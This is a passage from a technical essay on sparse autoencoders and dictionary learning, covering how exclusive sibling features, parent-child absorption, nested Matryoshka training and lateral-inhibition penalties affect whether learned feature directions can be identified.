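The data still determine the differences between siblings. Subtracting a brown cat's vector from a brown dog's gives d_dog − d_cat, whatever v is. This is the direction that turns a cat into a dog, and it may be what someone needs to change a model's behaviour. But the data don't determine a direction for "dog" on its own, or the cosine similarities between siblings. Three equally spaced siblings centred on the origin have pairwise cosines of −0.5, and adding a long enough shared vector to all three brings those cosines arbitrarily close to 1.

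The ambiguity arises whenever the group's total weight is constant, even if its features aren't exclusive. If the weights are probabilities, for example, 70% dog and 30% cat total 1, just as 100% dog does, so the group can be shifted in the same way. If the dog's weight is instead 1 on one token and 2 on another, the shift adds v to the first and 2v to the second, and no single offset can cancel both. But if the weights vary by about 5% around 1, a shift of length 1 changes the data by only about 0.05, which noise may hide.

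Silence also helps, but only partly. If the group is silent on some tokens, the shift changes only the other tokens, so the offset can't absorb it (though a parent atom could). But with fixed weights, a group of three siblings that is sometimes silent contributes one of four possible vectors, and the data don't determine which one is silence. Choosing the most frequent one is reasonable because it gives the sparsest codes.

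### Conventions that fix the shift

One common convention centres each group's atoms on zero and puts the overall mean in the offset. Another sets one atom in each group to zero and measures the others relative to it. Ghahramani and Jordan's model in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (1997) adds one vector from each group, and they note that it has more parameters than the data can determine. They avoid estimating a separate mean by using the pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares. When groups have equal sizes, this gives every group the same mean. Sübakan and colleagues instead assume that all groups share one atom. Shifting the groups can always make one chosen atom from each coincide, so this assumption is also just a convention for fitting the data. However, their learning algorithm also requires the shared atom to be only weakly correlated with the others,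 which does restrict the dictionary.

The table applies the four conventions to one coordinate of an activation vector. The invented values are 7 for a brown dog, 5 for a black dog, 3 for a brown cat and 1 for a black cat, and the four kinds of animal are equally common.

| Convention | Offset | Dog | Cat | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred groups | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| "Cat" and "black" set to zero | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
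| Pseudo-inverse | none | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "Cat" and "black" equal | none | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Every row reproduces all four values, with a difference of 4 between dog and cat and of 2 between brown and black.

Different penalties also select different shifts. If the atoms must have unit length, the active sibling i has weight ‖dᵢ + v‖ after a shift v. Let pᵢ be the share of tokens on which sibling i is active. The exclusive lasso minimises the sum of pᵢ‖dᵢ + v‖², which centres the siblings on their frequency-weighted mean. The plain lasso minimises the sum of pᵢ‖dᵢ + v‖, which centres them on their geometric median. If one sibling accounts for more than half the tokens, the median is that sibling, so the offset absorbs its atom and the code represents it by having no sibling active. (Both results are derivations.) So even if the exclusive lasso gives the same sibling atoms in every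 training run, the agreement may only reflect the shift that the penalty selects.

### One choice from each pool

Codes with one active member per group are older than sparse autoencoders. A vector quantizer represents an input by the nearest of m stored vectors, so these vectors form a single group in which exactly one atom is active. In *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (1994), Hinton and Zemel combined several vector quantizers into a factorial vector quantizer. Their network has d pools of m units, picks one unit from each pool, and adds the units' output vectors to a bias. With dm units, it can form mᵈ different codes.

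They trained it to minimise the number of bits needed to describe an input, counting the bits that name the chosen units and the bits that correct the reconstruction. The training set was 200 small images of curves, each drawn through five points at random heights. Four pools of six units described a new image in about 25 bits, 7 for the code and 18 for the errors. After training, each of the four pools represented the height of one segment of the curve. A single pool of 24 units needed about 40 bits.

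During training, the network uses probabilities for the units in each pool rather than selecting one unit. These probabilities add up to one, so adding the same vector to the output weights of every unit in a pool and subtracting it from the bias leaves the expected output unchanged. The shift ambiguity therefore applies in full, but it doesn't harm compression because every shifted version reconstructs the images equally well.

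In *Factorial Learning and the EM Algorithm*, Ghahramani trained the same kind of network by alternately estimating the active units and the output vectors. In one test, each image contained one horizontal and one vertical line on a 4 × 4 grid. Given two groups of four units, the network used one group for horizontal lines and the other for vertical ones. Making every horizontal template slightly brighter and every vertical template darker by the same amount would leave the reconstructions unchanged. Two of the solutions had mean squared errors of 1.20 and 1.78. Such a shift in brightness can't explain this difference, so training must also have stopped at different local optima.

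The number of dimensions such data occupy shows the same ambiguity. In *Unsupervised Learning of Mixtures of Multiple Causes in Binary Data*, Saund used nine images, each with one square in any of three positions on the left and another in any of three on the right. Six units can describe these images, one for each position. Principal components analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, needed only four directions and the mean image. Those four directions match the number of independent differences between siblings, two for each side.

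Saund wanted each unit to predict only the half of the image it controlled, and traced the difficulty to addition. When outputs are added, one unit can be wrong about a pixel without increasing the error if the others cancel its mistake, which is how a shift stays hidden. Saund therefore replaced the sum with a rule under which conflicting outputs from active units produce an uncertain prediction for a pixel, which counts as an error. With this rule, the network learned one unit for each position, and each unit left the other half of the image neutral.

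Dayan and Zemel (1995), in *Competition and Multiple Cause Models*, propose another rule for combining causes. It is more competitive than the "noisy-or", in which any active cause may switch an output on, but less competitive than a scheme in which only one cause generates each output. Lücke and Sahani (2008) go further and let only the strongest cause determine each pixel. Causes in these models compete to explain an output, so a dog and a cat could both be present and explain different pixels, whereas at most one sibling in an exclusive group can be present. Neither rule carries over directly to sparse autoencoders, whose decoders add their atoms.

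### Sparsity limits and penalties

The strongest results assume an exact limit on the number of active atoms. For dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) greatly reduces the amount of data needed. With r atoms and at most k active, on the order of r³/(r − k)² data points are enough if they are spread well over the subspaces that are each spanned by all but one of the atoms. For 768 atoms with at most 64 active, that is about 900 times an unspecified constant.

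How the data points are distributed among combinations of atoms can matter more than how many points there are. Nine points in three dimensions, with three on each plane spanned by two of the three atoms, can fit two different dictionaries. This counterexample disproves an earlier published theorem. Nine points divided four, three and two among the planes can have only one dictionary. The analysis also assumes that the data span as many dimensions as there are atoms. Exclusive data never do so if there are at least two groups, every group is always active and the weights are fixed.

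Garfinkle and Hillar prove a second theorem, for dictionaries that minimise the total number of nonzero weights instead of limiting the number used for each input. It gives the same guarantee but needs more data, 88 tokens per pair in the ring example instead of 16. Finding such a dictionary is intractable in general. They leave open whether a version of the theorem would cover an efficient method based on the l1 norm.

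*Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum of the average l1 penalty, so that no small change in the atoms lowers it. If no two atoms have a cosine above μ in absolute value, the condition allows on the order of 1/μ² active atoms. However, the result covers only dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, and a local minimum need not be the global one. It also assumes random supports, either drawn uniformly from all sets of a given size or including each atom independently, and neither model produces exclusive siblings.

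None of these theorems covers minimising the exclusive lasso over dictionaries, and two small derivations suggest that such a result would need extra assumptions. The first assumes that all atoms are perpendicular with unit length and that all weights are close to 1. Dogs appear on 7% of tokens and cats on another 3%, independently of the colour. If the "brown" atom is tilted slightly towards "dog", reproducing the same data requires a slightly lower dog weight on all brown tokens, which makes it negative where there is no dog. The plain lasso penalises the tilt, because the absolute dog weight rises on 93% of brown tokens and falls on only 7%. The exclusive lasso penalty barely changes on brown tokens without an animal, so the change in the total comes mainly from those with a dog, where the penalty falls, and those with a cat, where it rises. Dogs are more common, so the total falls. The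 true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, although the best tilt is only about one degree. Requiring non-negative weights prevents this, because a brown cat would need a negative dog weight.

The second problem remains with non-negative weights. Suppose training turns a spare atom in another group into a copy of "dog". A weight of 1 on "dog" can then be split equally between the two atoms. The plain lasso penalty stays the same, but the exclusive lasso penalty falls from ½ to ¼, and with n copies in n groups it falls to 1/(2n). The exclusive lasso thus rewards duplicating a sibling across groups. A limit on the number of active atoms would discourage the copies, since each one takes a place that another concept could use.

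## Why exclusive siblings do not settle the parent feature

For the results above, we assumed that every atom is a sibling. If each family also has a parent atom, such as "animal", part of the parent's direction can move into or out of each child without changing the data. A rule about which children may occur together does not prevent this.

### A free number for each child

Write p for the parent atom and c for a child atom, with weights z_p and z_c. For any number s,

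z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + s z_c) p + z_c (c − s p)

This is the transformation by Peng and colleagues that turned dictionary A into dictionary C in the animal example, except that s can now have either sign and differ between children. For children c₁ to c_M, it replaces each cᵢ with cᵢ − sᵢp and the parent's weight with z_p + Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ. For example, it could subtract 2p from "dog", add half of p to "cat" and leave "horse" unchanged. Every child keeps its weights, so the same child is active on each token and the siblings remain exclusive. The parent also stays active on the same tokens, except where its new weight is zero.

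A family with M children therefore has M free numbers. Unlike the earlier shift ambiguity, this one allows movement only along p but does not require fixed weights. It also affects the differences between siblings. For example, c_dog − c_cat changes by (s_cat − s_dog)p, so the dictionary does not directly give the direction that turns a cat into a dog.

The identity also holds when "dog" and "cat" are both active, so knowing that they never occur together can't remove the ambiguity. Requiring non-negative weights removes part of it, because a negative s, which moves some of the parent into the child, is then possible only if z_p is at least |s|z_c on every token where that child is active. Dictionary B, where absorption was complete, meets this condition because it had s = −1 and equal weights.

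### What each penalty charges

Since the data allow all these dictionaries, a penalty has to choose among them. Take the token x = p + c, where p and c are perpendicular and have unit length. The true dictionary uses two atoms with weight 1 each. An absorbed dictionary uses a single unit-length atom, (p + c)/√2, with weight √2. In between, the child atom can tilt part of the way, to a direction along c + tp. The parent then has weight 1 − t and the child √(1 + t²). The table gives the costs, leaving out the factor ½ in the exclusive lasso. (The costs in the table and the results on tilt that follow it are derivations.)

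| Penalty | True atoms, t = 0 | Half tilt, t = ½ | Absorbed atom, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active atoms | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lasso | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Exclusive lasso, parent in its own group | 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Exclusive lasso, parent among its children | 4 | 2.62 | 2 |
| Group lasso, parent in its own group | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Group lasso, parent among its children | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.41 |

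The count and the lasso both favour absorption. The exclusive lasso favours it even more strongly if the parent is in the same group as its children, because it then adds a penalty when "animal" and "dog" are active together. If the parent has its own group, the exclusive lasso penalty is 2 with or without absorption. The group lasso penalty is the same in both cases only if the parent and children share a group.

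The exclusive lasso penalty is the same for the true dictionary and the absorbed one, but it is lower between them. Along the path from one to the other, the penalty is 2 − 2t + 2t², which is smallest halfway, where the child atom is "dog" with half of "animal" added. The l1 term that earlier helped to silence inactive groups also breaks the tie in the wrong direction, because it adds a penalty of 2 to the true dictionary and only 1.41 to the absorbed one.

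### The tilt when strengths vary

Real features vary in strength, so let the parent have strength a and the child strength b, both changing from token to token. Keep p fixed, allow negative weights, and give the parent its own group. After a tilt of t, the parent's weight is a − tb and the child's is b√(1 + t²). The average exclusive penalty is

E[(a − tb)² + b²(1 + t²)] = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2tE[ab] + 2t²E[b²]

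which is smallest at

t = tan(angle) = E[ab] / (2E[b²])

The angle, measured from the true child towards the parent, is zero only if E[ab] is zero, which can't happen when both strengths are positive. If a and b are always equal, the angle is 26.6°. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it is 20.6°. If the parent is always twice as strong as the child, it is 45°. Whenever the two strengths are proportional, exactly half of the parent's contribution moves into the child atom.

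A small tilt lowers the penalty because it reduces the parent's weight by tb but increases the child's weight by only about t²b/2. Tokens such as "creature", where the parent occurs alone, don't counteract this, because they have b = 0 and the tilt leaves their penalty unchanged.

Exclusive siblings make the problem slightly worse because only one child is active at a time, so the best tilt for each doesn't depend on the others. If "dog" and "cat" were always active together, with all strengths equal to 1 and the same two groups, both would draw on the same parent weight, and the best tilt would fall from ½ to ¼.

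### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption in a small artificial experiment. Each input was a sum of up to four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with weight 1 when active. Feature 0 was active on 25% of the inputs and the others on 5% each. They trained an l1 SAE with four latents on these inputs. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the atom for feature 1 became the sum of the two features, and the latent for feature 0 no longer fired on inputs that contained feature 1. The two features outside the hierarchy were unaffected.

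The parent in this experiment occurred alone four times as often as with its child, and the SAE still absorbed it. Tokens with only the parent can reveal the direction of p, but they don't force the parent's latent to be active when a child is present. The experiment had only one child, so it didn't test exclusive siblings.

Chanin and colleagues' spelling tests on real models involve exclusive children, although they didn't set out to study exclusivity. The parent is "starts with S" and its children are latents for particular words, such as "short". A token is only one word, so these children are strictly mutually exclusive. The tests still found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs examined.

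Absorption can require only a small tilt, as the "short" example also shows. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the atom of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the cosine for the main "starts with S" latent. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent typically did on its own words, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching the "short" latent off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its atom, switching the latent off had no significant effect. A child of strength b can absorb a parent of strength a with a tilt of only a/b, so a low cosine between two atoms is weak evidence that neither has absorbed the other.

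### A threshold for the opposite kind of absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when absorption should occur. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who measured parent and child latents in Gemma-2-2B.) Their parent has a unit direction v, and their child atoms are

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

The directions rᵢ have unit length and are perpendicular to v and to one another, and α sets how much a child differs from its parent. Each child is active independently of the others. An input with k active children is their sum, which contains k copies of v and one rᵢ for each active child.

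They compare two ways to encode such an input, with a cost of λ for each active atom. A dictionary of children uses k atoms and has no error, so it costs λk. A dictionary with only the parent uses one atom and loses all the rᵢ, so it costs λ + α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² with two active children and 1.5α² with three, and it approaches α² as the number grows. With one active child it is infinite, because both dictionaries then use a single atom and the child atom makes no error, so using the parent gains nothing.

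For exclusive siblings, the infinite threshold rules out absorption only in the sense used here, where the parent replaces its children. For Chanin and colleagues, absorption means that a child takes over from its parent, and the atoms uᵢ are already absorbed in that sense because they contain v. The infinite threshold then works against representing the parent separately, because each token needs only one absorbed atom, with a penalty of λ, while coding v and rᵢ separately would incur 2λ. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their notion, which concerns the atoms a dictionary contains, from Chanin and colleagues' notion, which concerns when latents fire.

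Their experiments don't cover exclusive siblings either. The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 artificial settings, but this check compared the same two costs on simulated inputs and counted only those with at least two active children. In SAEs trained on such data, the crossover was within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAE kept both a parent atom and atoms for the differences between children.

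For Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues measured how much more closely SAE atoms matched parent directions than child directions in word families from WordNet. On held-out families, this gap followed the order their theory predicted, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. However, they varied the number of active children by combining the activations of one to four child words, and exclusivity rules out more than one active child at a time. They also found that adding the parent direction to the model's activations made words from the parent category more likely. Adding a child direction had the same median effect, so this kind of steering can't be used to distinguish p from p plus some of c.

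### Recovering when a parent fires

The theorem by Peng and colleagues for hierarchies assumes exclusive siblings. Exactly one of the two children is active whenever the parent is, so the parent never occurs alone. Each child must have at least some fixed probability of being the active one, and the active weights must have a joint density on the interval from 0 to 1 that stays between two positive bounds. A child can therefore be much stronger than its parent on some tokens and much weaker on others. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees that any dictionary whose reconstruction error is close enough to the best possible has latents with the right activation patterns for common families.

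The argument is easiest to follow for one family with three atoms, a parent p and two children, c_dog and c_cat, where each token activates the parent and one child. This version is a derivation, but the published proof also works by intersecting supports. Because the weights vary separately, the dog tokens fill part of the plane spanned by p and c_dog, and the cat tokens fill part of the plane spanned by p and c_cat. Another dictionary with three atoms needs a pair of atoms for each plane. Any two different pairs share an atom, which must lie on the line where the planes meet, the line of p. The other two atoms can lie anywhere in their planes that allows valid weights.

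So siblings help locate the parent as long as "dog" sometimes occurs without "cat" and "cat" sometimes occurs without "dog", even if they aren't strictly exclusive. The argument also depends on the size of the dictionary. With a fourth atom, each plane could have its own pair, and no single latent would need to fire on all animals. Peng and colleagues' condition on the atoms rules this out, since four atoms in a three-dimensional space are linearly dependent.

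Chanin and colleagues' experiment differs mainly in the strengths. There, parent and child always had weight 1, so every input with the child had the same family component, p + c, which one atom could represent. Peng and colleagues point out that in their own setting a child can be stronger than its parent. A negative s would then make the parent's weight negative on some tokens, so s must be at least 0. Their theorem doesn't determine which of these values s takes, so it doesn't cover the children's directions.

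In this setting, if the true child is perpendicular to the parent and the dictionary has to reproduce the data exactly, any positive s increases both the parent's and the child's weights. The lasso and the exclusive lasso therefore both select s = 0, which gives the true child. This is again a derivation, and it depends on tokens where the parent is arbitrarily weak compared with the child. If both strengths always lie between 0.9 and 1.1, non-negative weights still allow a tilt of up to 0.82. The lasso would select the full 0.82, and the exclusive lasso would select about 0.5.

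### Species, cities and prefixes

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on Top-k SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on vectors from two embedding models. (An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so these aren't the token activations that SAEs usually decompose.) They used three hierarchies:

- The first letter and the first two letters of 200,000 English words.
- The continents and countries of 69,182 cities and towns.
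- The names of 123,495 species, with categories from kingdom down to genus.

For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that identified it best on half of the data, then measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the other half. The average score was highest in the two largest SAEs at every level of all three hierarchies. As the SAEs grew, it also became more common for a parent and its child to both have good latents.

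In the spelling test, the parent feature disappears and comes back. For each word beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the latent for initial "a" fired.

| SAE size | Active latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle SAE, the "ab" latent's atom was close to 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom. If those two atoms are nearly perpendicular, the middle SAE's atom tilts about 23° towards the parent, "a". The atoms for "ap" and "as" were similar mixtures.

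Size may not be the main cause, because the number of active latents also grew. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that the parent vanished more because there were too few active latents than because there were too few atoms. This fits the first row of the cost table, since an SAE with too few active latents uses one fewer on every token by absorbing the parent.

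The results for cities are weaker evidence about whether parent and child features are active on the same input. Peng and colleagues embedded one question asking which country a city is in and another asking which continent, and scored each level on its own question. Without such questions, no SAE reliably detected the continent. An SAE may therefore have a latent for "Europe" that isn't always active when its latent for "France" is. The results for words and species names don't have this problem, because every level used the same inputs.

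None of these tests determines the directions of the children. The labels only mark when a feature should fire. Even in their simulations, where the true atoms were known, Peng and colleagues removed the parent's component from the true and learned child atoms before comparing them, so every value of s in the identity would pass.

### Nested training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training objective so that a parent can't stay silent without a cost. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first m latents. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of their reconstruction errors:

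Σ_m ‖x − b − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖²

Suppose "animal" comes early in the order and "dog" comes late, so the smallest dictionary has no dog atom. On the token p + c, that dictionary's squared error is 2 if the animal latent doesn't fire and 1 if it fires with weight 1. Absorption requires one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now increases the error in the smallest one.

Nesting also limits the tilt that an exclusive lasso causes. For the same token, one can derive that the best tilt is L/(1 + 2L) instead of ½ when the penalty has strength L (again without the factor ½), a single inner dictionary contains only p, and the full dictionary reconstructs the token exactly. At L = 0.1, the angle falls from 26.6° to 4.8°.

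Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on an artificial tree of features in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents stopped firing whenever a child was active. In the Matryoshka SAE, they kept firing, and the atoms closely matched the true features. It isn't clear whether the children were mutually exclusive. As described, each child is sampled given only its parent, which would let siblings occur together, but the diagram appears to mark some children as exclusive. In any case, the experiment doesn't compare exclusive children with non-exclusive ones.

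They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using five nested dictionaries. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate in the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. The children in this test are individual words and therefore exclusive. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% without nesting, and took about 50% longer to train. Giving more weight to the full dictionary's error improved Gemma's performance with the reconstructed activations but increased absorption, which supports the view that the small dictionaries had reduced it.

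### What nesting leaves mixed

Nabeshima's earlier post, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method with a similar tree. The learned parent atoms contained a little of each child, and the child atoms contained a small negative amount of their siblings. Training on every possible nested dictionary at every step didn't help. A commenter reproduced the pattern with one parent, two children and a single inner latent, then found the same mixture in an ordinary SAE with only one latent.

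This follows from the reconstruction error. Let all strengths be 1, and let 40% of animal tokens be dogs, 40% cats and 20% neither. The best single atom is the main direction of the data, which a short calculation gives as

p + 0.43(c_dog + c_cat)

If "dog" and "cat" were independent but equally common, the parent's share of each child would be 0.48 instead of 0.43, so exclusivity reduces the mixing only slightly. When a dog is present, the dog atom cancels the cat component in the parent. If the parent's weight reproduces the animal component exactly, the dog atom points along 0.57c_dog − 0.43c_cat. When every animal is either a dog or a cat, with equal frequency, the parent takes half of each child and the two child atoms point in exactly opposite directions. This is the same shift ambiguity as before, except that the parent absorbs the siblings' mean instead of the offset doing so.

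A reply under the post questions whether the mixture is a mistake. The tokens form three clusters with high cosine similarity, and an atom meaning "one of these three" could reasonably include something of each. Such an atom is a sensible feature for detecting animals, but it isn't the p that generated the data. *Feature Hedging* (2025) names the problem, attributes it to the reconstruction loss, and finds that it is worse in narrower SAEs. It also proposes an improved variant of the Matryoshka SAE, whose inner dictionaries are narrow by design.

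Nesting also assumes that the parent enters the order before its children, and the same discussion gives an example where this could fail. If no latent represents it, a parent with strength 2 on 30% of inputs adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the average squared error, while a child with strength 10 on 15% of inputs adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. Training would probably learn the child first, and the child's atom could then absorb the parent.

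The outcome also depends on how many latents the inner dictionary gives the family. Peng and colleagues consider a family of features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every pet is either a cat or a dog. With one latent, the best dictionary has it fire on all pets. With two, the best dictionary has "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent for pets in general. With three, a general pet latent can return. An inner dictionary that gives this family two latents would therefore learn the absorbed children, and the nested loss would not correct them.

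### Requiring perpendicular children

Requiring each child atom to be perpendicular to its parent removes the free number s more directly. If the true c is perpendicular to p, the inner product of c − sp with p is −s, so the requirement allows only s = 0. This fixes all the children in a family at once, whether or not they are exclusive.

Requiring children to be perpendicular to their parent gives the right answer only if the model itself uses perpendicular refinements. Park and colleagues' theory predicts that it does, after rescaling the output vectors, but Nava and Wyart found that the refinements are only approximately perpendicular. If the true child has a cosine of 0.3 with its parent, the requirement turns it by about 17°. Some hierarchical SAE architectures force the parent to fire whenever a child does, but this can't replace the requirement because it excludes only full absorption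 and still allows every s that keeps the parent's weight positive.

One can also approach perpendicular children by penalising the parent less. If the exclusive lasso multiplies the parent's squared weight by a factor w, the best tilt becomes

t = wE[ab] / ((1 + w)E[b²])

With equal strengths and w = 0.1, the angle is 5.2° instead of 26.6°. At w = 0 the cheapest children are exactly perpendicular, but the penalty then no longer discourages the animal latent from firing on tokens that have nothing to do with animals. (These results are derivations too.)

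Some of Peng and colleagues' measurements suggest that SAEs can reach nearly perpendicular atoms without being forced to. Among the latents for "a" and for two-letter beginnings such as "ab", the median cosine between atoms was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. If siblings differ from their parent in perpendicular directions and all tilt by the same amount t, the cosine between two of them is t²/(1 + t²). The medians would then correspond to tilts of about 0.41 and 0.09, though the cosine is the same whether the siblings tilt towards the parent or away from it.

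Enforcing the requirement during training is harder than checking it afterwards. The atoms can't all be perpendicular, so the constraint has to apply only within families, and the training objective would need to specify which atom is the parent and which are its children.

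## Where the groups come from

The exclusive lasso needs groups of atoms, which an SAE doesn't provide, so someone must specify them or infer them from data. Wrong groups do harm because the penalty makes atoms in the same group compete even when their concepts can occur together.

### Inhibition between pairs of atoms

One can replace groups with a separate penalty for every pair of atoms. In 2011, Gregor, Szlam and LeCun, in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*, proposed minimising

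‖x − Dz‖² + Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ|zᵢ||zⱼ|

The number Sᵢⱼ sets the penalty for activating atoms i and j together. The matrix S is symmetric, and its diagonal is usually zero. Gregor and colleagues began with a strict ban on certain pairs and then replaced it with a penalty, so a code can still activate a penalized pair if both atoms are needed for the reconstruction. If the other coefficients are fixed, atom i has a lasso penalty proportional to Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ|zⱼ|, so its threshold rises with the activity of the atoms that inhibit it.

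Let Sᵢⱼ be L for siblings and zero for all other pairs. After halving the objective, the penalty is the exclusive lasso's products of pairs without its squares. Those squares sit on the diagonal of the matrix and form the ridge term. The table shows what dropping them does to three groups of perpendicular atoms at L = 1. (The results in this subsection are derivations.)

| Original magnitudes | Exclusive lasso | Products of pairs only |
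|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| (3, 2.8) | (1.07, 0.87) | (3, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |

Without the ridge term, the penalty doesn't shrink the winner and can separate close rivals. A convex penalty could separate them only by shrinking the winner to 0.2 or less. However, the penalty without the ridge term is no better at zeroing out a group that contains only noise.

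Like the strict ban on two active siblings, however, this penalty is not convex. At L = 2, the group (3, 2.8) has two local minima, (3, 0) and (0, 2.8), and an algorithm that reaches the second will stay there although the first fits better. With perpendicular atoms, the whole objective remains convex up to L = 1 because the reconstruction error curves upwards enough to compensate. But with a large dictionary, such as one with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions and 4,096 groups of four, the objective is non-convex at every positive L. This is because one can change the weights without changing the reconstruction or the total in any group, and in that direction the reconstruction error is flat while the penalty curves downwards.

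### Atoms on a tree

Gregor and colleagues used the matrix to impose a hierarchy on small image patches. They placed the atoms on a tree and set Sᵢⱼ to zero if one atom was an ancestor of the other. For all other pairs, Sᵢⱼ was proportional to the number of links between them, so siblings inhibited each other less than distant cousins did. The penalty is zero only if all the active atoms in a code lie on one branch.

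Exempting ancestors lets "animal" and "dog" be active together without a penalty. For the token p + c, the penalty is then zero for the true atoms, the absorbed atom and every tilt in between. Unlike the exclusive lasso, this penalty doesn't favour a tilt, but it doesn't prevent one either. (This too is a derivation.) A single tree is also a much stronger assumption than exclusive siblings, because it would make "brown" compete with "dog" unless one were an ancestor of the other. A language model would therefore need several trees with no inhibition between them.

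Gregor and colleagues' basic algorithm for computing a code starts with all weights at zero and repeats three steps. It calculates the inhibition that the current code puts on each atom, changes the weights slightly to reduce the reconstruction error, and then shrinks each weight in proportion to its inhibition, stopping at zero. A faster version, modelled on the FISTA algorithm, adds momentum. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time. Gregor and colleagues could not prove that any of these methods finds the minimum, so they compared them with an exhaustive search that fitted each patch to every branch and kept the best fit. That search gave an average objective value of 20.58 with no penalty.

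| Penalty strength | FISTA, total cost | FISTA, penalty part | Coordinate descent, total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21.67 | 0.00 | 21.79 |
| 0.2 | 21.12 | 0.28 | 21.68 |
| 0.1 | 20.63 | 0.87 | 21.19 |
| 0.05 | 19.64 | 2.01 | 19.94 |

Gregor and colleagues conclude that the fast methods compare well with the exhaustive search. The codes from that search are possible solutions at every penalty strength and always give an average objective of 20.58, so any higher average means that the fast method missed the minimum on some patches. At strength 0.8, where FISTA's codes respect the tree almost perfectly, their average objective is at least 5% too high. At 0.05 it is below 20.58, but only because the codes violate the tree. The averages don't show how many patches ended up on the wrong branch, which is the error that matters for identifying a sibling.

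The learned dictionary matched the tree. Coarse patterns were near the root, and atoms further along a branch refined them while keeping a similar orientation. But Gregor and colleagues had chosen the tree before training. In another experiment, they put the atoms on a grid, with inhibition in a ring around each one, and the learned dictionary also matched that layout, with similar orientations close together. A dictionary that fits its assigned structure is therefore weak evidence that the data had that structure.

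### Learning the matrix

Gregor and colleagues also learned S from the data. Their method alternates between updating the codes, the dictionary and S, and it lowers the inhibition between atoms that are often active together. Setting every entry of S to zero would minimise the penalty, so they fix the total inhibition for each atom and cap each entry. With the codes and dictionary fixed, finding the best S is a linear programme.

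They tested this on 13,233 photographs of faces, halving the resolution and taking a random 48 × 48 pixel patch from each. The dictionary had 20 filters of 16 × 16 pixels, which the model could place anywhere in the patch. The matrix acted on each filter's average activity in 36 regions, giving 720 units. To see what the matrix had learned, they switched on five random units and repeatedly moved one to wherever the inhibition was lowest. The resulting images had facial features in plausible places and long continuous edges, although each filter covered only a small part of a face. The matrix had evidently learned which parts go together. The experiment did not test whether it could recover a known set of exclusive groups.

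There is a reason to doubt that it would. Suppose that four atoms are active independently on 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of inputs, always with weight 1, and that the cap allows each atom to spend all its inhibition on one partner. The linear programme chooses the pairing with the fewest joint activations. It pairs the most common atom with the rarest and the middle two with each other, for a total joint rate of 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, against 0.11 and 0.14 for the other pairings. No two of these atoms exclude each other, but the fixed budget has to go somewhere, and it goes where low frequencies make meetings rare. (This is a derivation for fixed codes.)

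### Overlapping groups

An atom can belong to several groups. The "dog" atom belongs with other species, but it might also belong to a group of pets or of working animals. Kong and colleagues allow this by summing the squared l1 norms of overlapping groups, and the penalty remains convex.

They built their groups from pairs of features whose similarity exceeded a threshold. In housing data with 14 variables, a threshold of 0.93 gave eight overlapping pairs. They expected only one feature from each pair to be selected, but pairs are a poor substitute for a group. If three siblings form one group, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) both have a penalty of 1. If they form three pairs, the pure code has a penalty of 2 and the even mixture only 1.33, because each coefficient's square now counts twice. The matrix in *Exclusive Sparsity Norm Minimization with Random Groups via Cone Projection* (Huang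 and Liu, 2015) shows this double counting, since each feature's diagonal entry is the number of groups that contain it. With 16 siblings in pairs, each square counts 15 times. Dropping the diagonal, as Gregor and colleagues do, removes this bias toward mixtures but makes the penalty nonconvex.

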